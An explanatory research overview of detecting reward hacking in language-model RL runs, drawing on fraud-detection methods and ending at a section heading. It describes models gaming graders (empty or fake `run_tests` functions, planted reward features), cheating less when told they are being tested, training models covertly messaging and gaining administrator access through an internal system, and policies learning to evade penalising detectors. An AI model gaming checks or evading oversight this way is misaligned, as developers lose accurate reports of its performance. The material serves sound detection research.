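# Detecting Reward Hacking During Reinforcement Learning Runs with Methods from Fraud Detection

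## Reward hacking in a training run, and how far it resembles fraud

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the set-up instead of doing the task. The US standards agency NIST similarly describes it as a model converging on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. Developers would like to catch reward hacking during training, a task that resembles a bank's search for fraudulent payments. Both involve a long stream of events, all but a few of them legitimate, and too few people to check them all. Banks have worked on this problem for decades, but how much of their practice suits a training run depends on how a run works.

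### How a run works

A training run starts with a model that can already write and follow instructions. Researchers call this model the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs. The developer supplies *environments*, each with a set of tasks, the tools the policy may use, and a *grader* that scores its attempts. A *rollout* is one attempt at one task, including its full transcript and score. At each *step*, the software draws a batch of tasks, the policy attempts each one several times, the grader scores the attempts, and the software updates the policy once. The software occasionally saves a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*.

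The running example is a training run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step (16 attempts at each of 16 tasks), or 102,400 rollouts in total. This size is ordinary for research. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of when hacking takes over a run, recorded 325 runs on programming problems, with more than 75,000 steps and 19.3 million rollouts in total. Its runs averaged roughly 230 steps and 257 rollouts per step, with 16 to 64 attempts per task. The models were small, at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

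The update compares attempts at the same task. A common method subtracts the task's average score from the score of each attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts pass (score 1) and 12 fail (score 0), the average is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The software then makes outputs with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely. If all 16 attempts score the same, every difference is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. If only one attempt passes, it gets +0.94 and the other fifteen get −0.06 each. Many implementations also divide these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which raises the single pass to about 3.9, compared with 1.7 for each pass when four attempts pass.

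Nothing in this arithmetic depends on how an attempt earned its score. The grader's score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the developer would award after inspecting everything, which nobody can afford to do 102,400 times. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the true reward for output $y$ on task $x$ as $r^\star(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, and define the proxy gap as

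$$\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

An attempt that passes the grader without doing the task has a proxy reward of 1, a true reward of 0 and a gap of −1. Every kind of grader leaves such gaps. A reward model that imitates human ratings can favour a confident tone. A language model acting as judge misses some kinds of error. Even unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, applies to all of them. The more strongly training optimises the score, the further the policy moves into outputs for which the score was never a good guide.

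### One exploit, from rare to common

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives a clear example of reward hacking. The policy solves programming problems and can exploit a loophole by writing its own version of `run_tests`, the function that checks the solution. A separate ground-truth check shows whether the solution really works. Some policies wrote a `run_tests` that returned immediately and tested nothing. Others wrote wrong tests to match their own wrong answers, printed the test values instead of comparing them, or defined a helper with a familiar name, such as `assertEqual`, that raised no error on a mismatch. In a milder version, the policy checked only the elementary cases in the problem statement, as a lazy but honest programmer might.

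The researchers sort rollouts by whether the policy overwrote the tests and whether the solution passes the real tests. They use the label "reward hacking" only for solutions that pass the policy's own tests and fail the real ones. But a policy can also successfully overwrite the tests and have a correct solution. An audit that compared only outcomes would not flag that rollout, because it has no proxy gap, but the update would still reinforce the overwriting.

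Suppose that at the start of the running example the policy writes an empty `run_tests` in one attempt out of a hundred. That is two or three rollouts per step, and about 92% of steps will contain at least one. On an easy task, where twelve honest attempts also pass, the hack and every honest pass get +0.19, so the update reinforces them equally. On a task that the policy cannot yet solve, the hack is the only success in its group and gets the full +0.94. The policy therefore learns the exploit first from the hard tasks. Because all tasks share one set of weights, a habit rewarded on one task also appears on others, and the simulator that Deng and colleagues built includes a term for this influence between tasks. More hacks mean more groups that contain a hack, which leads to still more hacks. Once all 16 attempts at a task are hacks, they all score 1, so the differences are zero and that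 task does not push the policy back towards honest solutions.

The reward curve looks healthy throughout. Suppose that at some step 100 of the 256 rollouts solve their task and 156 fail, so proxy and true reward both average 39%. Later, 60 of the failures have become hacks, which raises the proxy reward to 62.5% and leaves the true reward at 39%. If hacks start to displace attempts that would have succeeded honestly, the true reward falls as well. Under a stricter formal definition, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, reward hacking occurs only when expected true reward declines. An alarm based on that definition would come too late, since the exploit can be well established while true performance is merely flat.

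### How common it is in 2026

Published cheating rates for frontier models run from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the model and the test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test.

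A low cheating rate on a recognisable test may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, reports results from a benchmark still under construction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of rollouts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. In one environment Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

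The measured rate of cheating depends as much on the audit method as on the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 transcripts of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks one by one and found cheating in 37.1% of all passes under the ordinary prompt. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of logs in one case and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. A share of passes will exceed a share of all logs when most attempts fail, but this is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, and treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses cases. It found no clear trend with capability. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research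 Institute, lists studies with conflicting results on that question.

These rates all come from tests of finished models, so they don't give the share of hacked rollouts in a developer's own training run. That share also changes from step to step. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model in the study exploited flawed task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. Because training can increase reward hacking, it makes sense to look for it there.

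Waiting for the finished model also wastes compute, because every training step after an exploit spreads teaches the wrong thing. The damage may also extend beyond the exploit. In an Anthropic experiment, models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports some of the same effect in training environments outside Anthropic. Prevention alone looks unlikely to be enough. Deng and colleagues argue that closing every loophole in advance gets harder as environments grow more complex, and Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

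### Four measures of a detector

A *detector* is anything that scores rollouts, checkpoints, environments or whole runs for signs of hacking. It might be a keyword search, a statistical test or a second language model that reads transcripts. Four quantities describe how well it performs.

- The *base rate* is how common hacking is among the cases under examination, before anyone consults the detector.
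- *Recall* is the share of real hacks that the detector flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest cases that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real hacks.

Recall and the false-positive rate belong to the detector, at least for as long as the behaviour it reads stays the same. Precision depends on the base rate too. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

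$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

If the detector in the running example has a 5% false-positive rate and a recall of 70%, the latter purely an assumption, it flags about 13 of the 256 rollouts in a step with no hacking, and about 5,100 over 400 such steps. At a base rate of 1%, it catches 1.8 of the 2.6 hacks in an average step and also flags 12.7 rollouts without hacks, for a precision of 12%. When half the rollouts contain hacks, it flags about 90 of them and 6 rollouts without hacks, and precision rises to 93%. Each flag from the same detector is therefore least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when a correct flag would be most useful.

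### The working conditions of fraud detection

Fraud teams face similar arithmetic. *Value Detection Rate* (Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore, 2023), a short paper from JP Morgan's AI research group, sets out the standard formulation. Each payment has features that the bank can see and an unknown label, fraud or not. Fraudulent payments are orders of magnitude rarer than honest ones. The bank can inspect only a small fraction of payments, so a model estimates the probability that each one is fraudulent, and investigators check those ranked highest.

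Reliable fraud labels are hard to get because a bank often learns of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, perhaps weeks later, and may never learn of frauds that nobody notices. Fraudsters also change their methods when the old ones stop working. Partly for this reason, practitioners train a detector on one period and test it on the next, as Dervovic and colleagues describe. A random split of old data would hide any decline in the detector's performance over time.

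Reward hacking, like fraud, is rare, at least early in a training run, and there are too few investigators to check everything. The 1,518 transcripts that Kouremetis audited would cover just under six of the 400 steps in the running example. Labels are also partial, as they are for fraud. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspection or on language models acting as judges, and both make mistakes. Efroni's remedy is to plant exploits in the tasks and have a program recognise with certainty when they are used. This gives reliable labels only for the planted exploits.

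Labels can also come late. Rogero recounts a case at OpenAI in which models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. A fraud investigator would find it familiar that the abuse was discovered through a side effect and soon resumed by another method.

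Dervovic and colleagues rank payments by the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount of money, and on two public datasets this captured more fraudulent value than ranking by probability alone. This method has no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning, because rollouts have no monetary value. The nearest equivalent to the amount of money might be how much a rollout changes the policy. A reviewer would then see a suspicious lone success on a hard task before an equally suspicious pass on an easy one. This argument rests on the arithmetic of the update and would need testing on real runs.

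### Where the comparison breaks down

The developer sees far more than a bank does. A payment record holds an amount, a time, a merchant and a few other fields, and the bank doesn't see the planning behind a fraud. Training software can log every rollout in full, including each command, each file edit and any reasoning the policy wrote down. However, the log is an incomplete record of the policy's motives. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning, did not consistently admit to it when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

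Frauds come from many people who mostly do not know each other, whereas all 256 rollouts in a step come from one policy. An exploit that works will therefore recur in recognisably similar form across otherwise unrelated tasks, so a developer can use methods that link cases together. But honest rollouts also share quirks. When the policy changes its coding style, hundreds of them start to look odd in the same week of training, which produces clusters of false alarms. Statistical tests that assume independent cases will underestimate how often these clusters occur.

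Reward hacking does not stay rare during a training run. A payments network would collapse well before half its transactions were fraudulent, but a training run can continue with half its attempts exploiting the reward, and its reward curve will still rise. Any method that treats unusual behavior as suspicious is therefore useful only for a limited period, because honest attempts become the unusual ones once the exploit takes over.

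A fraudster has a purpose before the first transaction and watches for signs of the bank's controls, whereas an exploit in a training run usually begins as an accident of sampling. The policy changes only through the updates, so a detector that merely reads the logs does not affect it. If the developer subtracts reward from flagged rollouts, the policy trains against the detector, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that it can then learn hacks the detector misses. Unlike a bank, a developer can therefore choose how much pressure there is to evade detection.

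"No plan" is probably right for a small model that arrives at an empty `run_tests` by chance, but it needs some qualification for the strongest models. They begin a run with a great deal of information about tests and graders, and Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit written rationale for the exploit. The models at OpenAI that passed messages through a management system were doing something closer to organised fraud than to finding an exploit by chance. For a frontier model, "no plan" means at most that the policy has no information about the detector.

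The largest practical difference is that the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the policy learned the exploit, whereas money that has left a compromised account is often gone. If hacking took hold at step 240 of the running example and the alarm sounds at step 300, the developer can go back, repair the grader and resume, losing 60 steps, or 15,360 rollouts. Each further step of *detection delay*, the number of steps between the *onset* of hacking and the alarm, loses another 256 rollouts. Choosing the checkpoint requires a definition of onset, and researchers do not share one. Deng and colleagues place it at the first step where at least half the rollouts hack, while *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants a known bias in the reward to pinpoint the step.

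## Before the run: defining onset and estimating when it will come

A developer needs to define onset before training starts, because the definition determines which alarms count as late and gives a forecast a definite event to predict. Researchers used at least four definitions in 2026. In the running example, these definitions place the onset of a single outbreak up to 33 steps apart.

### Three thresholds on the share of hacks

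Call the definition from Deng and colleagues the *half rule*. If $H_t$ is the share of rollouts at step $t$ that hack, onset is

$$t_{50}=\min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}.$$

If a run never reaches one half, its last step counts as its onset. This keeps the run in the averages, but it makes a run with no hacking look like one that reached one half at its last step.

Wong, Engels and Nanda, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compare hacks with honest successes instead. With $h_t$ for the share of rollouts that exploit the loophole and $c_t$ for the share that are correct, their *crossover rule* is

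$$t_{\times}=\min\{t : h_t > c_t\}.$$

They also count a policy as hacking if it answers correctly less than half as often as the starting model. This covers policies that stop attempting the task and produce whatever a monitor scores highly.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), a study of what a policy learns before it starts hacking, uses a lower threshold. Its *25% rule* puts onset at the first checkpoint where hacks make up at least a quarter of rollouts for two evaluations in a row. Requiring two evaluations guards against noise, which tends to make a rule that fires at the first crossing fire too early. In a batch of 256 independent rollouts with a true hacking rate of 25%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The real spread is wider because attempts at the same task are not independent.

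Correct answers and hacks together cannot exceed 100% of rollouts, so once hacks pass one half, they outnumber correct answers. If both rules use the same labels, the crossover rule therefore can't give a later onset than the half rule. Both studies train on the `run_tests` loophole with 992 LeetCode problems, but they label hacks differently. Wong and colleagues count only successful hacks with wrong solutions. Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts to cheat, and working solutions that come with a harmful `run_tests`. They call the function harmful if it accepts a placeholder that always returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The broader label makes $t_{50}$ earlier, possibly earlier than the crossover.

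### CHERRL's two judges

All three rules need someone to label hacks. That is feasible when a program can check the answer, but much harder when a language model grades essays or medical advice against a written rubric, because nobody observes the true quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets round this by planting the flaw. Its training environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric in the ordinary way. The other looks only for a planted feature and returns $b=1$ if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy trains on the sum:

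$$J_{\text{proxy}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 \text{ in the main runs.}$$

The planted features were particular words, blessing phrases (which the researchers call "tone"), self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a 27-billion-parameter model served as both judges. Training used the datasets VerInstruct, for following instructions, and HealthBench, for health questions.

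Because the researchers log both scores, they can compute the average gap at each step,

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\bigl(J_{\text{proxy}}(t,i) - J_{\text{clean}}(t,i)\bigr),$$

which is just $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earned the bonus. They also compute $M(t)$, the percentage of top-scoring answers (proxy score of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern for the shortcut, and skip any step with fewer than 20 such answers. They smooth both series over five steps, giving $\widetilde G$ and $\widetilde M$. The *gap rule* then places onset at

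$$\min\{t : \widetilde G(t) \ge \Delta \ \text{ and } \ \widetilde M(t) \ge m\}.$$

No single pair of thresholds is obviously right, so they try twelve, combining $\Delta$ of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with $m$ of 15, 20, 25 or 30%. Each pair gives an onset date. The most common date becomes the reference onset (the earlier one in a tie), and the earliest and latest dates form an interval around it.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Reference onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
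|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Two other settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, produced no hacking. The researchers suspect that the policy didn't discover the bonus because it too rarely wrote answers that would earn it.

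The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common in good answers, so ordinary training for quality also spreads it, whereas a ratio below 1 means that this training discourages it. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets, which is consistent with this effect, but there were only six runs, and the rows at the top of the table follow the pattern only loosely.

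The format run's interval is 142 steps wide because the shortcut spread slowly. When the researchers directly asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. In training, the format shortcut took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% prevalence, whatever the size of the bonus. In the other five runs, prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. A single onset step therefore describes those five runs fairly well, but it describes the format run badly.

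Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers from before, around and after onset, without knowing which were which. Pairs of them gave the same label 85% of the time. This supports the claim that people can see the shortcut in the text, but it doesn't validate the exact step chosen as onset. The clean score is also limited by the judge that gives it, since any bias the judge already has counts as quality.

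### What the choice does to the date

Suppose in the running example 1% of rollouts hack until step 148. The odds of hacking then grow by about 5% per step and are even at step 240. Correct answers stay at 35% until then, roughly the solve rate that Wong and colleagues report when hacking breaks out. Each hack opens a gap of 1, so $G(t)$ equals the share of rollouts that hack. CHERRL's gap thresholds become 16, 20 and 24% when rescaled to this larger maximum.

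| Rule | Share of hacks required | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Gap rule | 16% (up to 24%) | 207 (207–217) |
| 25% rule | 25%, twice running | 219 |
| Crossover rule | more than 35% | 228 |
| Half rule | 50% | 240 |

The 33-step spread amounts to 8,448 rollouts. An alarm at step 225 would be 18 steps late by the gap rule and 15 steps early by the half rule. The rules would nearly agree on a steeper curve but could differ by well over a hundred steps on one like CHERRL's format run. Published detection delays are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same rule and labelling scheme.

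The policy is already hacking at every one of these dates. Even at step 207, about one rollout in six is a hack, and a developer who wants a policy from before the outbreak would have to go back to around step 148.

The half rule suits forecasting because it is simple and hard to trigger by accident. The gap rule or the 25% rule seems better for scoring alarms, because an alarm raised only once half the rollouts show hacking comes too late to help much. However, the gap rule needs a clean score for every answer, which a developer has only in a planted set-up. The developer can therefore use it to grade a detector on test runs, but not as the alarm itself.

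### Scoring an alarm

Fraud analysts faced the same scoring problem with telephone records. *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001), a set of conference slides, shows the call log of a customer whose account was taken over. The log lists six ordinary calls from New York in early January, then three fraudulent calls from Boston within about five minutes, just before two in the morning. A legitimate call follows later that day, and then two more fraudulent ones. The phone company needs to know which accounts have been compromised so that it can act, and labelling each call correctly matters much less. A training run corresponds to the account, and a rollout to a call.

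*Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999), the conference paper behind the slides, defined this as a separate class of problems. It extended their earlier work on detecting fraud through suspicious changes in a customer's behaviour. The slides give the value of a correct alarm as a function of the onset, the time of the alarm, the alarms already raised and the data. Several alarms about the same fraud aren't worth several times as much as one. False alarms have a separate cost, which analysts should measure per unit of time.

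The training run is a natural unit of time for counting false alarms. Each detector threshold then gives an average detection delay in runs with hacking and an average number of false alarms per run. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds gives an *activity monitoring operating characteristic*, or AMOC, curve. If the detector misses the hacking in a run, the delay should be counted from onset to the last step, which is 160 steps for an onset at step 240 in a 400-step run. Otherwise, missing hard cases could lower a detector's average delay.

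Accuracy per rollout does not show any of this. Over the first 181 steps of the example, a detector that never flags anything labels about 98.7% of rollouts correctly. Late hacks matter least to an alarm, but they are the most numerous. If hacking goes on to approach 100%, 91% of the run's hacks come after step 240. A detector that misses every hack before step 240 and catches every hack afterwards, with no false positives, then has 91% recall and about 96% accuracy over the whole run, but gives no warning until half the rollouts are hacks.

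The best point on the curve depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a delay in detection. Suppose that one detector has an average delay of 5 steps and 0.5 false alarms per run, that another has an average delay of 40 steps and 0.05 false alarms per run, and that reward hacking occurs in half of all runs. The fast detector saves an average of 17.5 steps per run but raises 0.45 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a false alarm is less harmful than losing about 39 steps of training. That is probably true if a false alarm only leads someone to look quickly at a few transcripts, but it may not be if it stops a large run overnight.

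A detector's value also depends on how soon people would notice the problem without it. *A Generalization Of The Amoc Curve* (2022) accounts for this when scoring a system for detecting anthrax outbreaks. If doctors had more than a 5% chance of diagnosing a case on their own, the expected warning time fell below half an hour at rates under 0.1 false alerts per hour. By analogy, a detector that finds only blatant exploits would add little for a team that already reads a sample of rollouts every day. Nobody appears to have measured this for training runs.

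CHERRL scores detectors in two ways, by how many steps a guess is from the reference onset step and by how many steps it falls outside the reference interval. For the format run, a guess of step 383 is 82 steps off by the first measure and has no error by the second. Both measures treat early and late guesses alike, though the consequences differ. The main comparison, which includes a log-reading agent that the researchers built, covers six runs that all developed reward hacking, so it can't give a false alarm rate for runs without hacking. The detectors also searched the logs after training had finished, so the comparison measures how well they can date the onset in hindsight. A detector used during training couldn't compare early steps with later ones.

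### Simulating the run in advance

If developers knew roughly when onset would come, they could save more checkpoints and read more transcripts around that time, or choose a different training set-up. Deng and colleagues find that how often a policy hacks before training is not enough to predict onset. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach a hacking rate of one half. The same starting policy also reached that rate at very different steps when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task or the learning rate. Repeated runs of one recipe differed too, so Deng and colleagues predict a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step.

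Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the model's billions of weights. For each training task $i$ it stores three probabilities, that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. These make up the state $S_{i,t}$. The starting values come from sampling the untrained policy, 1,024 times per task for the `run_tests` loophole. Each simulated step then has two parts. SimHack draws attempts for the scheduled tasks from the current probabilities, which gives a table of counts $B_t$, and then updates every task's probabilities:

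$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The $\alpha$ term strengthens or weakens tendencies that a task already has. The $\beta$ term adds new ones, including ones that spread from other tasks. Both terms depend on each simulated attempt's score relative to the other attempts at the same task, as in the real update. The working version applies the rule to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and adds momentum to smooth the changes.

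The 992 tasks form almost a million pairs that could influence each other, far too many to estimate separately. SimHack instead gives each task a short list of numbers for the influence it sends and another for the influence it receives. Deng and colleagues also use these numbers to rank tasks by how strongly they spread hacking.

Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. All but 20 use the `run_tests` loophole. In those 20, the policy can pass by hard-coding the examples shown in the task. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that had not been used to fit it. They then compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe.

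SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 27 steps for an onset at step 240. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets across the eight recipes was 0.85. As a baseline, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, which gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. SimHack did better because five runs give a noisy median, while it averages over a hundred simulated runs. The baseline's large error also means that a team that has seen an exploit take over at step 240 in one run should not expect it to take over at the same step in the next.

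Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never reached one half and all received the last step as their onset. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs, so SimHack is still more accurate. A cautious developer would plan around the early tail, the step by which a fifth of runs have already reached onset, but SimHack was barely better than the five real runs at estimating it.

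The forecasts were good enough to guide the choice of task order. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to pick four task orderings meant to delay hacking, and in real training their onsets came 96.6% later on average than those of four ordinary orderings. Onset came earlier when easy tasks were placed first or when the model made more attempts per task. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took 49, so the method saves compute once it replaces three large runs.

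SimHack needs earlier runs in which the exploit has already appeared and someone has labelled it, and the new run must draw on the same pool of tasks. It can forecast the exploitation of a known loophole under a new recipe, but not of a loophole that nobody has found yet.

### Rarity and task difficulty

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, seems at first to disagree about the starting rate. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and reached 50% in 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps, and "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. For starting rates above about 1%, each doubling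 saved three to five steps.

These runs changed only the word, whereas Deng and colleagues varied the recipe, so both findings can hold. Even here, the rate explains only part of the timing. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" but took more than twice as long, probably because copper objects fit easily into a forest story and weekdays don't. To fit "Tuesday" in, the model changed the kind of story it told, and the frequency of nine other words shifted by more than five percentage points. The "Tuesday" run also shows the drawback of a sharp definition, since it had no onset by the half rule.

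In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" and varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to write a short text under formal constraints. The total reward was a weighted average of the visible and hidden parts. When the policy had to meet every constraint to earn any visible reward, it almost never did, and "silver" took over in 38 steps. With only the easiest constraint active, the visible score was perfect from the start, and "silver" took over in 47 steps. With seven constraints and partial credit, the policy could keep improving at the visible task, and "silver" took 77 steps to take over. The researchers' explanation is that the two rewards compete, and a visible task the policy can still learn supplies most of the differences in score that drive the update. Banning the letter "v" made hacking easier, even though "silver" contains it, because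 the ban made the visible task harder.

Wong and colleagues found a similar effect with the `run_tests` loophole. On their standard problems, where the untrained policy solved 20%, every run without a monitor hacked. On easier problems, where it solved 49%, 60% of runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later. Part of that delay could come from the crossover rule, which sets a higher threshold when there are more correct answers. In the running example, the rule can add at most 12 steps, the distance between a 35% threshold and a 50% one, so most of the delay is probably real. The result also fits with the early onset under easy-first ordering, which leaves the hard problems, where few honest successes compete with hacks, for late in the run.

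The warning about tasks that are too easy may not apply to overwriting `run_tests`. In the "silver" runs, the hidden word earned extra reward on top of a perfect visible score, so using it still increased the reward after the task was solved. Overwriting `run_tests` earns no more than an honest pass, so on a task that the policy always solves, the update doesn't favour either approach.

### Estimating exploits too rare to see

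An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance would probably not appear in any of the 102,400 rollouts of the running example, so counting can't show whether its probability is rising. The research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lean towards an exploit, let the model finish, and then correct for how unlikely it was to begin that way. For one task the estimate is

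$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E(x_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the opening, $x_i$ the completed attempt and $E(x_i)$ is 1 if the attempt exploits the grader. The probability of the opening is $p$ under the model itself and $q$ under the source of the openings. That source is a copy of the model that the researchers fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning, and then asked to reason.

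The test used coding problems with deliberately flawed graders and compared the method's estimates with plain counts from up to 64 attempts per problem. At the first checkpoint, the true exploit rate was about 3 in 10,000 and the estimate was 3 in a billion. At checkpoint 15, the true rate was 45 in 10,000 and the estimate was 50 in a billion. The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and they fluctuated while the true rate rose steadily. By checkpoint 76, when the model exploited 35% of the time, the estimate was 1.4, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

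The early errors occurred because the method uses openings about cheating, which lead to deliberate exploits, while the model was finding most of its exploits by accident. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

The trend in the estimates did much better. From the slope over the first few checkpoints, the researchers predicted which types of exploit would later exceed a 10% rate, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so the ranking was perfect. But EleutherAI calls the result inconclusive. There were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negatives came from control training on data without exploits. The method therefore mostly had to distinguish between models trained on very different data, only one of which was learning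 to cheat. In a real run, every exploit arises from the same training data, and the one that spreads may be of a type that nobody is tracking. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, so the method still needs to be tested on reinforcement learning.

### A precursor in the policy's own judgements

Beigi and colleagues looked for warning signs during actual reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three loopholes, one of which let the policy pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how the policy might exploit those tests. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5.

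The policy's judgement of correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its prediction of the tests at 47, and its reasoning about exploits at 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164 by the 25% rule. A combined score, the share of known hacks on which the policy did well on all three questions, passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report the same ordering for nearby thresholds. They read the lead off averaged curves, however, so the lead in a new run may differ from 40 steps.

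Two quantities that both rise during training will seem to predict each other. To control for this, Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both their current hacking rate and their score. Checkpoints with a hacking rate under 5% but a high score reached a rate of 37% twenty steps later, while those with a rate of 15 to 30% but a low score reached only 25%. The score therefore adds information beyond the current hacking rate, at least for these three loopholes.

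EleutherAI observed that early exploits look accidental, which fits this sequence. At step 40, the policy's reasoning treated 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions, and by step 200 this had fallen to 14%. Recognition came after the first individual hacks but before hacking became common.

In one run from the same study, true performance gave an earlier warning than the hacking rate. The share of solutions passing the complete tests peaked near step 100, about 60 steps before onset by the 25% rule, and then fell. Much of the early decline came from solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones, which the researchers do not count as hacks. A developer running stricter tests on a sample of rollouts would have seen this decline without asking the policy any questions.

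An alarm based on the score can keep sounding after hacking has nearly stopped, a weakness that an AMOC curve would expose. At step 180 the researchers switched a copy of the policy to the correct tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding. However, the policy had kept the ability to hack. When the flawed tests returned 80 steps later, it resumed sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

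## Detecting sudden changes in the run's curves

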